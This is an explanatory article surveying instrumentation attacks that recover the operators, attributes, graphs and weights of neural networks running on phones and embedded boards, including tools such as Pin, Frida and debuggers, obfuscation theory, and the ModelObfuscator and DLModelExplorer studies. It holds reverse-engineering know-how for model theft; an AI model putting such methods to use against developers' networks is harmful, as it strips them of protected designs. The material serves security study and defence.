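# Instrumentation attacks that recover the operator structure of neural networks on user devices

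## How a neural network runs on a user's device and who can watch it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers learned from data, not on rules that a programmer wrote. Many networks now run on phones, cameras and small embedded boards instead of a company's servers. This keeps the user's data on the device, avoids the delay of contacting a server and lets the network work offline. It also gives every customer a copy of the network, which may have been expensive for its developer to design and train.

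Instrumentation means observing or changing a program while it runs. Programmers routinely use it to find faults and measure speed. In an instrumentation attack on a neural network, the person who controls the device uses instrumentation to work out which computations make up the network, how the developer configured them and how they connect.

### Operators, attributes, weights and the graph

An operator is one basic computation in a network. Take a small classifier that recognises a handwritten digit in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. It could consist of five operators:

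| Operator | What it does | Attributes | Learned numbers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Slides small grids of weights (kernels) over the image and takes a weighted sum at each position | 8 kernels of 5 × 5, stride 1, no padding | 208 | 8 grids of 24 × 24 |
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with zero | none | 0 | 8 grids of 24 × 24 |
| Max pooling | Keeps the largest value in each window | window 2 × 2, stride 2 | 0 | 8 grids of 12 × 12 |
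| Fully connected | Takes a weighted sum of all inputs for each output | 10 outputs | 11,530 | 10 scores |
| Softmax | Turns scores into probabilities | none | 0 | 10 probabilities |

Attributes are an operator's settings. The stride is the number of pixels by which the kernel or window moves at each step, and padding is a border of zeros around the input. Together with the kernel size they fix the size of the output:

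output side = (input side − kernel side + 2 × padding) / stride + 1

For the convolution in the table, this gives (28 − 5 + 0) / 1 + 1 = 24. A 7 × 7 kernel with one pixel of padding also turns 28 into 24, so someone who sees only the input and output sizes cannot tell the two settings apart.

The weights are the numbers that training produced. This classifier has 11,738, including the constants that the convolution and the fully connected operator add to their sums. Operators pass arrays of numbers, called tensors, to one another, and the pattern of these connections is the computational graph. This classifier's graph is a chain. Larger networks branch. For example, ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers, has addition operators that combine a convolution's output with an earlier result carried past it. No path leads back to an earlier operator, which is why *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik,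 Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) treats networks in general as directed acyclic graphs. The operators' types, attributes and connections make up the operator structure, which much of the literature calls the architecture.

### Interpreted and compiled networks

A phone normally runs only inference, which means computing an answer from an input. The network has already been trained on larger machines. Developers ship the trained network in one of two forms, and an observer has to look in a different place for each.

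An interpreted network is a data file. A general program on the device, the runtime, loads the file, rebuilds the graph and calls the matching function for each operator in turn. TensorFlow Lite, which Google now calls LiteRT, works this way, and its files hold the computational graph and the weights. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes TensorFlow Lite as the most common framework for networks on devices. For a network with twenty convolutions, the runtime calls its generic convolution function twenty times, with different attributes and weights each time. *NEUROSCOPE* (Wu, Zou and colleagues) points out that an analyst who studies only the runtime's machine code therefore learns almost nothing about the particular network. Everything specific to the network is in the data file, often in a format documented only by the vendor.

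A compiled network doesn't need a general runtime to interpret it. A deep learning compiler such as TVM or Glow turns the graph into machine code in advance, usually with one function per operator. It tailors each function to the operator's attributes, so two convolutions with different kernel sizes become different functions. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the compiler first merges neighbouring operators in the graph into fused ones, calculates in advance whatever does not depend on the input, and rearranges arrays in memory to suit the chip. The compiler may then rewrite an operator in simpler arithmetic (a fully connected operator becomes a matrix multiplication followed by an addition) and search for a fast arrangement of loops before it emits machine code.

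The compiled code may not resemble the network as it was designed. Liu and colleagues compared the code that three compilers produced for the first convolution of VGG16, an image classifier with 41 nodes in its graph. Glow produced densely branching code, while NNFusion, Microsoft's compiler, produced a short function that called a ready-made library. The operator is much easier to recover from code like NNFusion's, because the library call reveals it. Compilation therefore makes a network harder to read, but how much harder depends on the compiler, and the difficulty is a side effect, since compilers are designed to make networks run fast.

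Many devices also have an accelerator, a chip built for neural network arithmetic. Accelerators usually support only some operators, so the runtime divides the graph into parts and assigns each part to a processor that can handle it. The main processor runs its operators one after another and leaves each result in memory, where an observer can find it. The accelerator receives its part as a block. Wu and colleagues describe that part as a black box because the observer sees its inputs and outputs but none of the intermediate results.

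On a recent phone, an accelerator can hide everything but a network's input and output from the main processor. *AccretionLink* (2026), a paper about what people's posts reveal about them, used a text-encoding network compiled for the Tensor G5, the chip in Google's Pixel 10. The compiled file contained one subgraph with a single custom operator, and the runtime reported that the whole network ran on the accelerator. The main processor passes in 256 whole numbers and gets back 768 decimal numbers. This concealment is a by-product of the hardware's design, and it depends partly on a shortage of tools. Liu and colleagues limited their own system to ordinary x86 processors because graphics chips and accelerators lacked disassemblers (programs that turn machine code into readable instructions) and instrumentation tools.

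### The attacker's position

The attacker in these studies is a customer who has installed the app or bought the board, can run the network as often as desired, and can watch the program as it runs. For a compiled network, *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker has the complete executable, can run it and can monitor its memory. The attacker knows nothing about the design in advance and has none of the developer's training data.

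Nor are special inputs necessary. Most software does different things with different inputs, so an analyst has to search for inputs that reach every corner of it. An ordinary classifier carries out all its operators on every image. Li and colleagues rely on this when they ask only for inputs of the right format, and Liu and colleagues call a meaningless image sufficient for networks that process pictures. (A network that chose between branches according to its input would take more work.)

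*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", surveys attacks and defences for AI on phones. It divides such a system into four layers: the code that prepares the input, the stored model, the runtime, and any isolation the hardware provides. It then sorts attackers by where they intervene. Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider it realistic for attackers to observe execution on their own instrumented devices. Observing another user's live session is a much more demanding assumption, because the operating system normally keeps one app out of another's memory and the attacker must first get past that barrier. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), copying a whole model from a device requires either privileged software access or physical access, which the device's owner already has.

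An attacker who wants to steal a network's design can normally use their own device, since every customer receives the same network. They have reason to target another person's device when they want that person's data, or when the network has kept learning after delivery. Oygenblik and colleagues give the example of Apple's Face ID, which retrains on new pictures of its user, so each phone ends up with its own network.

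An attacker who owns the device often doesn't need instrumentation. If the developer left the model file in plain form, the attacker can unpack the app, find the file and read the graph from it. Watching the program run becomes worthwhile when the developer has encrypted the file, disguised it or compiled the model into the app's code. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model theft from devices, gives the example of an imaginary health app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes. The attacker unpacks the app and finds only an encrypted model, so they turn to the device's memory, where a usable copy has to appear before the app can run it. Instrumentation is used at this stage. The developer responds by moving the computation into a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area that the device's ordinary software cannot read. The attacker can then try to use signals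 that leak between the protected and ordinary parts of the device. If random shuffling obscures those signals too, the attacker can still query the network and train an imitation on its answers.

### What an attacker can recover, and what it is worth

An attacker can try to recover the operators' types, their attributes, the connections between them, and the weights. Studies differ in how many of these four they attempt, which matters when comparing their results, because recognising operator types accurately does not by itself give the attacker a working copy. Liu and colleagues count a recovery as full only if it includes the operators and their connections, the dimensions of each, and the weights. Wu and colleagues' system recovers the structure but not the weights.

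The four also depend on one another. Wu and colleagues point out that the numbers 1 to 8, found in memory, could be a 2 × 2 × 2 block or a 4 × 2 table, and the numbers alone don't show which. Similarly, an attacker can use a long run of weights only when they know the operator's type and dimensions. If a single convolution has five attributes with ten possible values each, an attacker who guesses faces 100,000 combinations. Neighbouring operators narrow the choice, because a convolution must accept as many channels as the operator before it produces. A wrong stride is usually easy to detect because the sizes downstream no longer fit. Confusing max pooling with average pooling changes no sizes, so a reconstructed network can contain this mistake and still run without an error message.

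One reason to steal a network's structure, even without its weights, is commercial. Finding a good design takes skilled labour and a lot of computing, and Wu and colleagues describe the architecture as intellectual property in its own right. This reason is weaker for some networks than for others. *SoK*, a survey of extraction through physical signals (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), observes that secret designs are usually modified versions of common ones. In such networks the modifications are the secret part, and a developer who used a public design unchanged has no structural secret to lose.

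The other reason is that knowing the structure helps with further attacks. This is true even for public designs, because the attacker still has to find out which one the developer chose. In the studies that Horváth and colleagues survey, every method for extracting weights through physical signals either recovered the architecture first or assumed that the attacker knew it. According to Wu and colleagues, knowing the structure also helps attackers try to determine whether a given record was in the training data, reconstruct such data, and mount adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer.

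Recovering a network also has legitimate uses. Liu and colleagues mention repairing an old network whose original files are lost, or moving it to new hardware. Oygenblik and colleagues wanted to help accident investigators. They simulated a self-driving car whose sign-recognition network kept learning on the road while someone fed it poisoned images, which taught it to misread signs carrying a hidden trigger. A detection method that could only query the network missed the trigger in every poisoned version, while one that examined the network recovered from memory found it every time. The second method ran in about a thirtieth of the time but raised four false alarms. Its running time excludes the recovery, which took up to about six hours, so the actual saving was smaller.

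### The tools and what each can observe

The tools in these studies are general tools for software engineering and security research, and none was made for stealing networks. They differ in how much detail they show.

Binary instrumentation frameworks, which insert extra code into a compiled program as it runs, give the most detailed view. The standard example is Intel's *Pin*, which does not need the program's source code and is used in Intel's own performance profiler, VTune. Such tools can record every instruction the processor executes and every memory address that instruction reads or writes. Zhou and colleagues used Pin to study disguised models, and Liu and colleagues used it to study compiled ones. The recordings can be very large, because a single convolution may involve millions of multiplications. Pin supports only Intel's processor family and compatible chips, so it does not work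 on most phones, which have Arm processors.

Function-hooking toolkits record less detail but work on more devices. They intercept calls to chosen functions, so the observer sees what goes into a function and what it returns without having to follow the steps in between. Frida, a widely used example, runs on Android, iOS and desktop systems, and can change a program's behaviour as well as record it. Neural networks are unusually well suited to hooking because function boundaries often match operator boundaries. Runtimes and compilers both tend to put one operator, or a few fused operators, into a single function.

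A debugger stops a program at a chosen point and lets the analyst read its memory and the processor's registers. On Linux, debuggers use ptrace, an operating system feature that lets one process inspect and control another. Wu and colleagues used ptrace on a Linux-based board. On their other test board, which had no operating system, they connected a hardware probe, a device that lets a debugger on a separate computer control the chip. Debuggers work on almost any device that permits them, but every stop takes time. Wu and colleagues limited the analysis of each operator function to ten minutes and carried out the full analysis only on a network's first run.

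In memory capture, the analyst takes a snapshot of everything in memory and searches it afterwards, which loses the order of events. The system of Oygenblik and colleagues combines snapshots of main memory and the graphics processor's memory. It needs both because the weights often lie in graphics memory as one unbroken run of numbers, and only the records in main memory show where one tensor ends and the next begins. They recovered 30 networks without error, the largest with about 94 million weights. These networks ran on unmodified TensorFlow and PyTorch, whose memory layout the researchers had worked out beforehand. An analyst would have to repeat that work for a vendor's private runtime.

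Other tools perform static analysis, which studies a program without running it. A decompiler such as Ghidra translates machine code into something like C. Li and colleagues used it to collect the code of each operator function, which they then classified with the help of a large language model. They observed the running program to learn what they could not determine from the code. Wu and colleagues used the analysis framework angr to find functions with deeply nested loops, the usual form of an operator. Symbolic execution replaces a program's inputs with unknowns and follows the code to obtain a formula for the result. For ReLU, the formula would be "the larger of x and zero", however the compiler had arranged the instructions. Symbolic execution is slow on large programs, so Liu and colleagues applied it to recorded runs and first discarded the instructions that did not affect the result.

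Static tools cover code that a given run never reaches, but they don't show intermediate values. They also fail on an interpreted network if its data file is unreadable, because the runtime's code is the same for every network. Analysts therefore usually combine static analysis, which finds the places worth watching, with instrumentation, which records what happens there.

### Side channels and queries

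Two other ways of extracting a network often appear in the same surveys, and their results do not transfer directly to instrumentation.

A side channel is an unintended signal that a computation gives off, such as the time it takes, the power it draws, the electromagnetic field around the chip, or the traces it leaves in a cache, the small fast memory that programs on one processor may share. The attacker infers what the network was doing from these signals without reading the program's data, whereas an instrumentation tool reads an operator's actual inputs and outputs. Horváth and colleagues, who cover time, power and electromagnetic signals, describe a passive attacker who is close to the hardware and has an identical device to practise on, and they assume that the target has no countermeasures. Several of the studies they review rank known architectures by how well each fits the measurements.

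Side-channel attacks can recover detailed information about a network. Huang and colleagues describe DeepCache, an attack that recovered operator types, attributes and weights of compiled networks from cache activity. Some side-channel attacks are also hard to distinguish from instrumentation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report an attack on phone graphics chips that used the timing records kept by TVM's own runtime and identified architectures with 97.2% accuracy, even when the operators' names were disguised. They classify it as a physical attack because the information comes from timing, although software on the device produces the records.

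Query attacks need no access to the device's internals. The attacker sends inputs through the network's normal interface, collects the outputs and trains a substitute on the pairs, which also works against a network on a distant server. According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker must know what kind of input the network expects and gather a large and varied set of it, which is hard when the inputs are, say, private medical images. They add that training the substitute takes computing time and that existing methods generally require the attacker to know the architecture and its dimensions already, which is the information an instrumentation attack is meant to recover. A substitute has whatever operators the attacker gave it, so its structure is not evidence of how the original is built, even if their outputs match exactly.

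## The theoretical case that correct execution reveals the operators

Researchers have given three reasons why a developer cannot easily hide a network's operators from someone who watches it run: a disguised network must restore its true values before computing with them, almost any input makes nearly all the code run, and an operator computes the same mathematical function whichever compiler produced it. All three reasons depend partly on how developers build and run networks today.

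### Restoring the true values

Most tools for disguising networks change only how the model file describes the network. They replace operator names with random strings, move the weights out of the file and into the app's code, or add dummy operators that copy their input to their output. Zhou and colleagues point out that the app must still give the right answers. If a convolution receives scrambled or encrypted weights, its sums come out wrong, and so does everything computed from them. The app therefore has to restore the weights before the arithmetic begins, and from then on the true values are in memory.

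The same reasoning applies to a more sophisticated disguise in MindSpore, a framework for building and running networks. The disguised network computes something different from the original unless the app supplies extra arguments. Zhou and colleagues consider this little better than disguising the file, because an attacker who has the app also has the arguments.

All this assumes that the app eventually performs the developer's original computation. It doesn't have to, because different networks can compute the same function. The digit classifier described earlier has a convolution with eight kernels. Its developer can put the kernels in any order and rearrange the weights of the fully connected operator to match. ReLU and max pooling handle each grid separately, so the order doesn't affect them. All 40,320 possible orders produce the same ten scores, apart from rounding. Someone who watches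 a reordered classifier sees weights that are correct for that computation, but the original order never appears in memory.

Reordering hides nothing of value, but a developer can make larger changes, for example by scaling one operator's weights and cancelling the effect in a later operator's weights. Zhong, Wu and colleagues, in *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks*, describe ways to change the structure as well, by splitting an operator into smaller ones (two convolutions with four kernels each instead of one with eight) or inserting pairs of operators that cancel each other out. They object that the attacker still recovers a working network, only a more complicated one. This objection is decisive if the attacker wants a working copy, but an attacker who wants the design gets a distorted version, whose value depends on how easily they can recognise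 the distortions.

The argument also shows only that the true values exist somewhere on the device, and an observer may be unable to read them there. A trusted execution environment, for example, can prevent an observer from reading them. Homomorphic encryption could in principle avoid restoring them at all, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Zhou and colleagues consider cryptographic techniques hard to use for networks on phones because of the computation they require.

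### One run exercises nearly all the code

A program that makes 30 independent yes-or-no decisions about its input has more than a billion possible paths, and a single run follows one of them. By contrast, the digit classifier's convolution performs the same 115,200 multiplications on every image, even a blank one. Zhong and colleagues name max pooling and ReLU as exceptions, since both select the larger of several values. But these operations usually compile to code without branches, because processors have an instruction that returns the larger of two numbers.

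Running an operator does not always reveal which operator it is. If every number that enters a ReLU is positive, the ReLU returns its input unchanged, just as a dummy copy operator would. If all the values in a window are equal, max pooling and average pooling give the same result. An observer who records instructions can still tell such operators apart, but one who records only inputs and outputs needs more varied data.

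Zhong and colleagues tested whether general-purpose obfuscators, tools that disguise ordinary programs, would protect compiled networks. They applied four obfuscators to six networks and attacked the results with an extended version of Liu and colleagues' system, which recovered the type and attributes of 98.5% of the operator functions. All 24 failures occurred in two transformer networks, where the recording of a single function exceeded the one-terabyte limit, so they were due more to a lack of storage than to successful concealment. One obfuscator made four of the networks run out of memory before they finished, so it could be tested on only the two smallest.

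These tools failed partly because they were designed for other kinds of programs. Many of their tricks work only on whole numbers, but the networks in the test computed with decimals. The tools also added false branches, but the conditions for taking them were practically never met, so any input still followed the real path.

However, compilers omit branches only by convention, and a developer can add them. Zhong and colleagues built a compiler that merges several major operators into one function and adds branches that depend on intermediate results. They first measured the range of selected values on the training data. At run time, the program runs the true operator if a value falls within its range and a dummy otherwise. The attack's random inputs often took a wrong branch, and the attack then recovered only 3.03% of functions in the three image networks and 47.18% in the three language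 networks.

Merging operators accounted for most of this reduction, lowering recovery to 12.12% and 62.21% on its own. In the image networks, adding branches protected only three more of the 33 functions. The study did not test branches without merging, so it provides stronger evidence about merging than about branching.

Some networks also branch by design. A mixture-of-experts network sends each piece of input to a few of its many sub-networks, so a single run may leave the others unobserved.

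### The same function in any code

The differences between compilers cause trouble for methods that recognise operators by their code. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu and colleagues' system needed separately trained classifiers even for different versions of one compiler. Wu and colleagues instead rely on the operator's mathematics, which does not change with the compiler. Zhong and colleagues give a small example, a 2 × 2 kernel applied to a 3 × 3 image. Memory holds the image as a row of nine numbers, in0 to in8, and the first output is

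in0 × w0 + in1 × w1 + in3 × w2 + in4 × w3

The compiler may calculate these products in any order, or several at once, but the sum must be the same apart from rounding. The formula also contains the operator's attributes. Positions 0, 1, 3 and 4 form two pairs with a gap between them, which matches a window two pixels wide on an image three pixels wide. The next output uses positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the stride is 1.

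Two operators with different names sometimes compute the same function. The digit classifier's fully connected operator turns eight grids of 12 × 12 into ten scores. A convolution with ten kernels of 12 × 12 would produce the same scores from the same 11,530 learned numbers. Nobody can tell from inputs and outputs which one the developer chose, but the choice doesn't matter to anyone who wants a working copy.

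Fused operators are a more serious problem. When a compiler merges a convolution with the ReLU that follows it, the function returns only the final result, so the negative sums never appear in its output. Wu and colleagues treat this pair as one of the twelve operator types their system recognizes, and the unusually large number of zeros in the output helps to identify it. Giving each combination its own type works for a few common pairs but becomes impractical for longer combinations. Twelve types allow 1,728 ordered sequences of three, before considering attributes, although many of these would make no sense in a real network.

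A compiler can also remove an operator. Batch normalisation rescales a convolution's outputs by numbers that are fixed after training, so compilers commonly absorb it into the convolution's weights. The compiled program has no normalisation step to observe.

An accelerator that runs a whole block of the network is the extreme case. The block computes the same function as it would on any other chip, but many different graphs compute that function, as the reordered kernels illustrate. An attacker who sees only the block's inputs and outputs therefore cannot tell which graph the developer wrote.

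### What sizes reveal about a convolution

The sizes of the arrays that enter and leave an operator are often easier to learn than its formula. For a convolution, the earlier formula relates them, once it allows for sizes that do not divide evenly:

output = floor((input − kernel + 2 × padding) / stride) + 1

"Floor" means rounding down to a whole number, because the kernel cannot take part of a step. Suppose that an observer sees an image of 224 × 224 pixels go in and grids of 112 × 112 come out, and that the stride is 2. At least three common settings fit:

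| Kernel | Padding | Input − kernel + 2 × padding | Divided by 2, rounded down | Output | Weights, for 3 input channels and 64 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 223 | 111 | 112 | 1,728 |
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 223 | 111 | 112 | 4,800 |
| 7 × 7 | 3 | 223 | 111 | 112 | 9,408 |

Widening the kernel by two pixels and adding one pixel of padding on each side leaves the output size unchanged, so different kernels can produce the same output size. For example, ResNet normally begins with a 7 × 7 convolution and MobileNet, a family of networks designed for phones, begins with a 3 × 3 one, but both reduce an image width of 224 pixels to 112.

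Wu and colleagues consider kernels from 1 to 7 pixels wide, strides of 1 or 2, and padding from 0 to (k − 1)/2, rounded down, where k is the kernel width. Of the 32 possible combinations, seven turn an input size of 224 into an output size of 112. All seven have a stride of 2, and there is one for each kernel width. Within these ranges, the input and output sizes therefore determine the stride but don't narrow down the kernel width. They also don't establish that the operator is a convolution, since pooling with a 2 × 2 window and a stride of 2 also halves 224.

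The number of weights would distinguish the three settings in the table. Zhou and colleagues similarly use the dimensions of the weights, along with the input and output sizes, to tell apart the few operator types that have weights. But their version of the formula also includes dilation, which spreads the cells of a kernel apart. A 3 × 3 kernel with a dilation of 2 spans five pixels. With two pixels of padding, it turns an input size of 224 into an output size of 112 and has the same 1,728 weights as the ordinary 3 × 3 kernel in the table. The two kernels can be told apart only by their input and output values, or by a record of which pixels the operator combined.

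### What general obfuscation theory adds

In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that no method of disguising code can perfectly hide the workings of every program from someone who has the disguised code. Under their standard of perfection, called a "virtual black box", anything an attacker can efficiently compute from the disguised code they could also compute just by querying the program.

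The proof constructs programs for which this is impossible. An attacker who has any efficient program that computes the same function as one of them can quickly reconstruct the original source code. Someone limited to queries cannot even determine one particular bit of that code noticeably better than by guessing. *Obfuscation* (Vitalik, 2026), an introduction by a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains that the core idea is to run a program on its own code, which requires having the code. The proof assumes, as most cryptographers believe, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

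Barak and colleagues extended the result to threshold circuits of fixed depth, under further assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A threshold gate switches on when a sum of its inputs passes a limit, which makes it a basic artificial neuron. Under these assumptions, some neural networks therefore cannot be perfectly hidden, even though they are simpler than programs in general.

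This does not mean that a given image classifier is one of them. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leave open whether useful programs could be protected in some weaker but still meaningful sense. Their standard is also much stricter than most developers need, because obfuscation that hid every operator but leaked one unimportant fact about the code would fail it.

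Researchers have found ways to obfuscate point functions, which accept one secret value and reject all others, as a password check does. But Goldwasser and Kalai argue in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that most programs of interest probably cannot be obfuscated against an attacker who has additional information. People attacking a network usually have some, such as knowledge of published designs, but the argument was not about neural networks and does not settle whether they can be obfuscated.

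Much of the later research has pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody should be able to tell which one a disguised version came from. For the digit classifier, this would hide which of the 40,320 kernel orders the developer used. It would also make the original indistinguishable from a restructured network of the same size that gave exactly the same outputs. However, no phone could run the disguised classifier. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Vitalik, 2026) reports that the most established schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, and that a faster design that relies on less tested assumptions is still infeasible.

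Developers are left with obfuscation methods that nobody has proved secure. Barak, in an essay on what the 2001 theorem means, calls the security of such methods "fuzzy" because no one has defined exactly what they should withstand. Testing therefore gives little assurance, since a real attacker will probably try something the testers did not. Zhong and colleagues measured their low recovery rates with attacks developed before their defence existed, so a new attack might recover more.

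## Experiments on interpreted networks with disguised model files

Disguising a model file should not protect a network from someone who watches it run if the network has to restore its true values before computing with them. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues tested a disguising defence of their own against static analysis only, and it stopped every tool they tried. In 2024, they observed networks disguised with the same defence as they ran, and recovered nearly all the weights and operator types.

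### What ModelObfuscator changes

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) presented a tool that takes a finished TensorFlow Lite network and produces a disguised model file and a modified runtime that can read it. The developer ships both in the app. The tool depends on TensorFlow Lite's public source code and its support for custom operators, which lets the modified runtime treat every disguised operator as a custom one.

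The tool combines five techniques:

| Technique | Change to the model file | Why the network still works |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Each operator gets its own random name | The modified runtime links each new name to the right code |
| Hiding weights | The weights move out of the file | The modified runtime's code contains them |
| False structure information | The file lists random output sizes, or gives every operator the largest size | The runtime does not use the listed sizes |
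| False shortcuts | The file lists extra connections between random pairs of operators | The runtime ignores them |
| Dummy operators | The file lists extra operators between random pairs of real ones | Their results do not affect the output |

Renaming hides each operator's type and also keeps anyone reading the files from seeing which operators are alike. The ten networks in the study contained 510 operators that shared only 50 type names, and renaming gave each operator a unique name. Hiding the weights also hides their dimensions, which are a clue to the operators' types.

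The disguised networks gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. With 20 false shortcuts and 20 dummy operators, they took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. Storage was the largest overhead because each renamed operator needs its own copy of the code, which added between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes to the app.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger slowdown in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning*. When they applied ModelObfuscator to six image classifiers, the average running time rose 61%, from 209 to 335 milliseconds. One possible reason is that dummy operators take up a larger share of the running time in a small network. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that LeNet, the smallest of their ten networks, took 38% longer on a workstation after the disguise, although the average increase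 was under 3%.

### Results against static analysis

In their 2023 study, Zhou and colleagues tested five tools that extract information from a model file. Three were converters, which translate a network into another format, and the fourth was a parser that read the file's data structure directly. The fifth, Smart App Attack, looked for a published network with similar structure and weights, which an attacker could study in place of the original. On undisguised files, the converters translated ten, nine and nine of the ten networks, the parser read all ten, and Smart App Attack found the right match for eight. After Zhou and colleagues disguised the files with all five techniques, no tool succeeded on any network.

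Any one of the techniques defeated the converters and the parser. Even false shortcuts did, although they leave the operators' real names and weights in the file, so these tools seem to have failed because they could not process an unusual file, not because the information was missing. Of the techniques used alone, only hiding the weights reduced Smart App Attack's matches, from eight to two.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the false shortcuts and dummy operators changed each graph, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two graphs are identical. With 30 shortcuts and 30 dummy operators, the disguised networks had an average similarity of 0.67 to their originals.

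This score is hard to interpret because different networks can also have very similar graphs. MNASNet and EfficientNet, two separately published image classifiers, score 0.99 against each other. MiDaS, which estimates distances from a photograph, still scored 0.92 against its original after the disguise, but MNASNet scores 0.94 against the original MiDaS. Someone who searched by graph similarity alone would therefore rank MNASNet as the closer match. The score does not measure how well the disguise would work against someone who could identify and remove the dummy operators.

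Zhou and colleagues did consider an attacker who went beyond the model file and examined the modified runtime, which now contained the weights. They expected this to require a lot of manual work and advised developers to disguise the runtime's code as well.

### MindSpore's extra input

According to MindSpore's *Dynamic Model Obfuscation*, the framework can disguise a network by restructuring it using either a random seed (a number) or a short function, which the developer chooses. The app must supply the same seed or function when it runs the network, or the results will be wrong. The documentation describes the function as more secure, though it is harder to set up and works only on CPUs.

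The function has to give the same true-or-false answer whatever numbers it receives. According to MindSpore's reference documentation, this answer controls branches in the disguised network. Ideally, nobody should be able to tell from reading the function that its answer never changes. One of the examples checks whether 7y² − 1 equals x². This is never true for whole numbers, because 7y² − 1 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, while a square can leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4.

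However, neural networks mostly compute with decimals, which the proof does not cover. For instance, y = 1 and x = √6 satisfy the equation. Another example in the documentation tests whether the sum of two absolute values is less than zero. This is false for all numbers, but that is obvious to anyone who reads the function.

According to MindSpore's documentation, a network stays disguised while it runs, which would make it better protected than one treated with ModelObfuscator. Zhou and colleagues disagree, for the reason given in the previous section, but they did not test any MindSpore networks. Their conclusion that existing disguises are not robust therefore has experimental support only for ModelObfuscator.

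It is also unclear which MindSpore tool Zhou and colleagues meant. They describe a scheme with an extra input but cite the documentation of a simpler tool for small devices. According to that documentation, *Model Obfuscation Tool*, the simpler tool adds operators and connections to the file and hides the operators' types. The documentation does not mention a seed or function. The simpler tool resembles ModelObfuscator, so the experimental results are more relevant to it than to the scheme they describe.

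### How DLModelExplorer works

Zhou and colleagues built DLModelExplorer to attack networks disguised by ModelObfuscator. They tested it against renaming, hidden weights and dummy operators. They left out false sizes and false shortcuts, which they considered the weakest techniques because neither changes the computation. The true sizes are visible when the network runs, and a shortcut is false if the network works equally well without it.

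Random names hide an operator's type from a human reader, but each name must still map to a function in the runtime so that the runtime can execute the operator. DLModelExplorer generates an input of the right format, runs the network and identifies which function carries out each operator.

The tool then records the weights after the runtime has restored them for the computation, so it no longer matters where the developer hid them. TensorFlow Lite prepares weights in the same way for every type of operator, which the researchers could learn in advance from its public source code. They obtained some attributes, such as a convolution's stride and padding, in a similar way.

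To find the dummy operators, DLModelExplorer makes one operator at a time pass on its input unchanged and compares the output with the normal one. If the two are identical, it classifies the operator as a dummy. The test can mistake a ReLU that receives only positive numbers for a dummy, but this should be rare in a large network, where a single ReLU may process thousands of numbers.

Finally, the tool identifies the types of the remaining operators. It sorts operators with weights into ordinary convolutions, depthwise convolutions (which apply a separate kernel to each channel) and fully connected operators, based on the sizes of their inputs, outputs and weights. For each operator without weights, it records the input and output, then tries operators from a prepared list until one produces the same output. It does not collect the attributes of operators without weights, so it has to guess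 them from the same data.

This last step can also confuse ReLU6 with ReLU. ReLU6 is a version of ReLU that replaces anything above 6 with 6, so the two give the same output if no input exceeds 6.

The attack needs at most two runs of the network per operator. Zhou and colleagues report that the whole attack took 5 to 20 minutes for each network.

### What the tool recovered

Zhou and colleagues used the same ten TensorFlow Lite networks as in 2023, all of which process images. Two came from Android apps, one that recognises fruit and one that diagnoses skin cancer. The other eight came from TensorFlow Hub, a public library of trained networks.

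The study used five metrics:

| Metric | Definition | Average | Worst network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights extraction rate | Share of weights extracted with no error of 0.0001 or more | 98.76% | 95.10% (MiDaS) |
| Weights extraction error | Largest error in each operator's extracted weights, averaged over operators | 0.000021 | 0.000036 (SqueezeNet) |
| Operator classification accuracy | Share of operators correctly classified as real or dummy | 99.89% | 98.88% (MNASNet) |
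| Name identification rate | Share of the operators classified as real whose type the tool identified | 98.39% | 91.18% (MiDaS) |
| Structure similarity | Share of operators with neither a wrong classification nor a wrong type | 0.98 | 0.91 (MiDaS) |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, 100% for weights and 99.87% for operator classification. The table's figures are more reliable because they match the results for the individual networks.

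The weights extraction rate seems to count weight arrays, one per operator, rather than individual numbers. SqueezeNet's rate of 96.30%, for example, matches 26 out of 27 arrays. Arrays differ greatly in size, so an attacker who recovered only the convolution's array from the digit classifier would have a 50% extraction rate but less than 2% of the learned numbers.

The weights extraction error adds little information. Zhou and colleagues calculated it only for weights they had already counted as successfully extracted, so it could not have reached 0.0001.

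The result for dummy operators is more impressive, even though guessing can produce a fairly high score. In a network with 60 real operators and 30 dummies, someone who called every operator real would be right 67% of the time. DLModelExplorer classified every operator correctly in nine networks, and its score for MNASNet corresponds to one mistake among 89 operators.

The name "structure similarity" is misleading because the metric does not measure how the operators connect. The paper's formula divides the number of wrongly classified or wrongly identified operators by the total, which would give an error rate of about 0.02, so the reported 0.98 must be the share without errors. The metric is also unrelated to the 2023 graph score of the same name. Huang and colleagues cite that earlier score of 0.67 as a measure of ModelObfuscator's protection, but it is not comparable with the 0.98.

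Half of the networks had no recorded errors in their weights, classifications or operator types. These were LeNet, PoseNet, SSD and the two networks from Android apps. MiDaS had the most errors, with about one in eleven operators misidentified, and the paper does not explain why.

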